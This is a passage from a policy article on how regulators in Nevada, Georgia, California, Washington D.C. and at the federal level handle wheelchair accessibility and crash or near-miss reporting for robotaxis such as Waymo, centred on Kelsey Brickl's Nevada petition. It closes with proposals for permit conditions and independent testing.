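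The European Accessibility Act, a directive on consumer products and services, has applied since June 28, 2025, whether or not a product uses AI. It covers services such as online shopping and consumer banking, so a shop or bank can't avoid it by replacing its website with an AI agent. Very small service companies are exempt, and others can argue that a particular change would be a disproportionate burden.

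In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published a standard on this subject, CAN-ASC-6.2, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the standard, organisations should involve disabled people throughout the life of an AI system and make sure the system treats them equitably.

The standard is voluntary unless the government adopts it in a regulation or a buyer writes it into a contract. A regulation under the Accessible Canada Act would apply only to federal bodies and federally regulated industries, such as banks, telephone companies and airlines. It could cover a bank's voice agent, but probably not a robot that delivers restaurant meals in Toronto.

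### Kelsey Brickl's petition in Nevada

Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, uses a power wheelchair that weighs 388 pounds. It doesn't fold, and she can't move from it to a car seat. *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) describes her attempts to arrange a ride from the Las Vegas airport to her hotel. One company quoted $373 each way and hung up when she asked why an ordinary SUV cost less. Another quoted $254 but only took wheelchairs up to 300 pounds. She and her husband switched to a hotel that sold a $1,000 "VIP arrival experience", which made the hotel responsible for finding a suitable vehicle.

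Waymo was preparing to launch in the same city. In June 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) published a notice of the company's application, addressed to people with a direct and substantial interest in it. On August 20 its commissioners approved Waymo, Tesla and Aviari, an Uber subsidiary. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Waymo and Aviari could each run up to 1,000 cars in their first 12 months and Tesla up to 5,000. All three had to meet the authority's requirements, including those on accessibility, before carrying passengers.

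On August 26, Brickl filed an emergency petition asking the authority to reconsider and to pause Waymo's launch until the company showed how it would accommodate people who use wheelchairs like hers. In *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026), she says she chose Waymo because Tesla had announced that it was developing an accessible vehicle and Uber had only a small share of the driverless market.

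The authority told Girnus that someone not a party to the case could challenge its decision only in court. Brickl called this "deliberate and circular" and said that, with her disabilities, she couldn't realistically bring an emergency lawsuit in Nevada. Fitzgerald points out that state law allows petitions within 15 days of a decision, a deadline Brickl met. But meeting the deadline doesn't settle whether someone outside the case can file a petition, and the authority did not explain its reasoning further.

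Waymo replied that it would comply with Nevada's accessibility requirements and was "actively assessing" how to go beyond them. It did not tell Girnus its plan.

The launch went ahead on September 14, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. Waymo announced that its airport service began on October 21, so its customers could make the journey that Brickl had struggled to book. On its help page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, Waymo tells Las Vegas riders who need such a vehicle to phone one of three local cab companies.

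That may be all state law requires. Under *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, the Nevada Legislature's chapter on driverless-car services, a company must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. If it can't provide one, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available". This is weaker than the rule Fitzgerald reports, which is that companies must provide accessible vehicles on request. If no cab in the city can carry a 388-pound wheelchair, the company apparently complies with the law even though it has no alternative to offer Brickl.

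The chapter also limits penalties, letting the authority impose a fine or suspend a permit only when a violation is wilful and endangers public safety. Leaving a wheelchair user without a ride may not count as endangering public safety. The authority therefore had its best chance to secure better service before it issued the permit.

### Why a legal alternative can be slower or dearer

Waymo riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles can book a wheelchair-accessible vehicle in the company's app, while riders in Phoenix call its support staff, who order one. All of these vehicles have human drivers, who can help secure the wheelchair. A driverless car could not do this without new equipment.

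A smaller fleet usually means a longer wait. Suppose 240 robotaxis and 10 accessible cabs are free at random points in Waymo's 24-square-mile Las Vegas service area. The average straight-line distance to the nearest one is

distance = 1 / (2 × √d)

where d is the number of free vehicles per square mile. That gives about 0.16 miles for a robotaxi and 0.77 miles for an accessible cab, nearly five times as far. If several wheelchair users want a ride at once, the last of them may have to wait until a cab finishes another trip.

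Nevada bars driverless-car companies from charging disabled passengers extra because of their disability, but its definition of "transportation services" covers only rides in fully autonomous vehicles, so the ban doesn't apply to what a cab company charges after Waymo refers someone to it. A cab won't always cost more, since Waymo's own fares are relatively high, but Brickl's quotes show how expensive a specialised ride can be.

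Federal rules set a better test for some other transport services, which can use separate vehicles for disabled people only if the service is equivalent. Regulators compare response times, fares, hours, areas served and limits on capacity. A referral to three phone numbers would be hard to defend under that test if the cabs were slower or more expensive, but the test generally doesn't apply to taxi companies that buy ordinary cars.

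Georgia requires even less than Nevada. Waymo's support staff told an Atlanta wheelchair user that the company always ensures accessible vehicles are available in a new city, SaportaReport reported. Waymo then launched in Atlanta without an alternative for wheelchair users, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*. State law did not require one and prevented the city from adding its own rule.

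Waymo says that it makes driving technology, not vehicles, and hasn't found an electric vehicle that is fully wheelchair-accessible and suits its equipment. The batteries in an electric car's floor do make it harder to fit a ramp. But General Motors had been developing a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi until it stopped funding the project in 2024, so money and priorities also matter.

Brickl's larger worry is that robotaxis will take business from the cabs that wheelchair users depend on. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* reports that Washington taxi companies must make 20 percent of their fleets accessible, and that they complete about 96 percent of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides, more than 166,000 in 2025. If these companies lost so many ordinary passengers that they closed, wheelchair users would lose most of their on-demand service,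 even if robotaxis never refused anyone. No one has shown that robotaxis have caused this, but the risk is a reason to monitor accessible rides across a whole city as well as within each company.

### What triggers a crash report

The main US reporting rule comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025, and applies to the companies that make or operate automated cars. They work through these questions:

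1. Was there a crash? This means a physical impact between a vehicle and a person, another vehicle or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car need not touch anyone if it contributed to another vehicle's impact.
2. Was the automated system on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended?
3. Does the company know about it? A complaint, lawsuit or news story is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it.
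4. Did the crash kill someone, send someone to hospital, strike a "vulnerable road user", set off an air bag or require a tow? If so, the company has five days to report it.
5. If not, did it cause more than $1,000 of property damage, or meet one of several other conditions, such as involving no other vehicle? Then the report is due by the 15th of the next month.

The definition of a vulnerable road user specifically includes people travelling in wheelchairs. But much of what has gone wrong for disabled people would still not qualify:

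| Event | Report to NHTSA? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a wheelchair user, who says they are hurt | Yes, within five days |
| A robotaxi breaks a blind pedestrian's cane without hurting them | Yes, within five days if this counts as striking the person, otherwise monthly |
| A robotaxi passes inches from a wheelchair user | No |
| A wheelchair tips over as its user swerves away from a robotaxi, with no contact | No |
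| A robotaxi stops across a curb ramp | No |
| A delivery robot blocks a ramp or knocks someone over | Probably not, because the order covers vehicles made primarily for roads |

Even when the order requires a report, the report may not show that a disabled person was involved. The order's definitions and triggers put wheelchair users in the same category as other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and they don't require companies to state whether a person was blind or carried a cane. Such details would most likely appear in the company's written narrative. NHTSA publishes most of the information it receives but lets companies request confidentiality for the narrative.

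Nevada's crash reports are even less informative. Companies must report the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average payments for injuries and property damage, for the first six months and the first 12 months of operation. The state keeps the individual reports confidential and publishes only combined figures, which contain nothing about victims' disabilities. Companies must also keep complaint records for three years, but the authority can inspect them only as needed to investigate a complaint and can't publish them.

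The 2025 changes to the federal order reduced reporting. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report every crash of a fully automated car, however minor. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often didn't follow up for several days anyway, while the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. The longer deadline probably matters less to a pedestrian struck by a car than the requirement that the company still report the crash.

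NHTSA can also investigate incidents that aren't crashes, if it hears about them. The order's limit is that it doesn't make companies volunteer them.

### What has changed since the 2023 complaints

Some near misses did reach a regulator, through complaints from the public. NBC Bay Area obtained more than 200 complaints about driverless cars that people had sent to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2023. One person wrote, "We had to hit the car with our hand." Roughly 30 percent of the complaints, or about 60, concerned safety in crosswalks. About one in five of the crosswalk complaints involved Waymo, and most of the others involved Cruise, which has since closed.

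The complaints became public only because journalists asked for the records. When NBC asked Waymo how often its cars had close calls, the company declined to answer.

California's DMV required crash reports only during testing, but most of Waymo's driving in the state is commercial service. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found no DMV report from Waymo on a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a man, or on a collision the next month that injured a cyclist, though it did find one about a car that ran over a vacuum cleaner. The federal database included the collision with the cyclist, so that crash was in public records even though The Frisc found no state report.

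The DMV planned to close this gap with new rules due in the first half of 2026. Companies would also have to report crashes in commercial service, within 24 hours if someone was hurt or killed. They would also have to report "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for an object that isn't there. That would be a useful precedent for reporting how a car behaves as well as when it crashes. The changes The Frisc describes would still not cover a car that edges towards a wheelchair user on a crosswalk without touching them.

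Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is also considering rules on how driverless cars behave. One proposal, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would lead to objective, repeatable tests and measures for tracking safety. It is at an early stage and doesn't yet require anything of companies. At this stage, NHTSA would ask the public how to assess the cars.

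### Near-miss reports, permit conditions and independent tests

Regulators would learn the most about events they now miss if companies had to report near misses, but the reporting could take considerable time. Waymo's published totals imply that its cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At an illustrative rate of one near miss every 10,000 miles, they would have had 10,000 in those six months. If each took half an hour to write up, Waymo would spend about 10,000 hours a year on the reports, more than half the hours NHTSA estimates for its entire reporting programme.

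Software could do most of the work of recording near misses. A regulator could define a near miss by distance, speed and braking, have companies count these events automatically, and ask for full reports on a random sample. Counting only the events that involve mobility aids would be less reliable, because a detector that overlooks canes would also leave cane users out of the count. Staff would need to check some footage for people the software had mislabelled. For delivery robots, the equivalent measure would be the minutes each robot spends on a curb ramp.

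Privacy is a fair reason to withhold footage, or a detailed account of the only power-wheelchair user on a particular street, but a weaker reason to withhold counts of near misses. A regulator could publish quarterly totals for broad groups, such as people who use wheelchairs, canes or guide dogs, and keep the recordings confidential. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, but these totals would reveal little about how a car works.

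Accessibility conditions in permits would address the problem Brickl raised. Jonathan Rogers, who runs Washington's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, called it a "big flaw" that the city had approved Uber and Lyft without requiring accessible rides. A bill before the D.C. Council would allow up to 200 driverless cars, also without requiring any to be accessible. Under the 20 percent rule for taxis, 40 of those 200 would have to be. Waymo objects that it can't buy accessible vehicles if manufacturers don't make them. Rogers replies that small taxi businesses have to meet the rule even though most don't own their cars.

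A condition based on service would avoid much of this dispute. The company could use human drivers for as long as it needed to, provided that wheelchair users paid the same fares and waited about as long as everyone else. It would have to publish the waiting times for both groups. This would cost more than listing phone numbers, and the company would probably pass some of the cost on to other riders, but it would also have a financial reason to develop an accessible robotaxi.

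The industry's other main objection is that local rules would vary from city to city. It made this argument against California's Senate Bill 915, which would have let cities regulate driverless cars but failed in 2024. The concern is reasonable for driving rules, since a car can't easily change its behaviour at every city boundary. It applies less to waiting times or fares, which companies already manage city by city.

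A single state or national standard would also avoid a patchwork, but only if it included accessibility. Nevada bars cities from imposing special requirements on driverless-car companies, and its own accessibility requirement is weak. A Missouri bill, HB 2069, would also block local rules and contains no accessibility requirement. In March 2026, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* urged the city to take a "proactive" role before Waymo arrived, but California sets most of the rules at the state level.

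Independent testing could find problems before the public does. Waymo already puts its system through a formal safety review and publishes the criteria, but the company itself decides whether the system passes. The planned federal tests could include a person who pushes a wheelchair backwards or stops halfway across a road. Companies could learn to pass a fixed set of tests without making their systems safer overall, so the testers would need to keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly.

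Waiting for such tests would delay any safety benefit from the cars, which Waymo now estimates at 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Regulators could avoid much of the delay by imposing the conditions when a company wants to add cars. Nevada's cap of 1,000 cars lasts 12 months. Before letting Waymo add more, the state could ask for the company's near-miss counts, an independent test with disabled pedestrians, and the waiting times of passengers who need a wheelchair-accessible ride.
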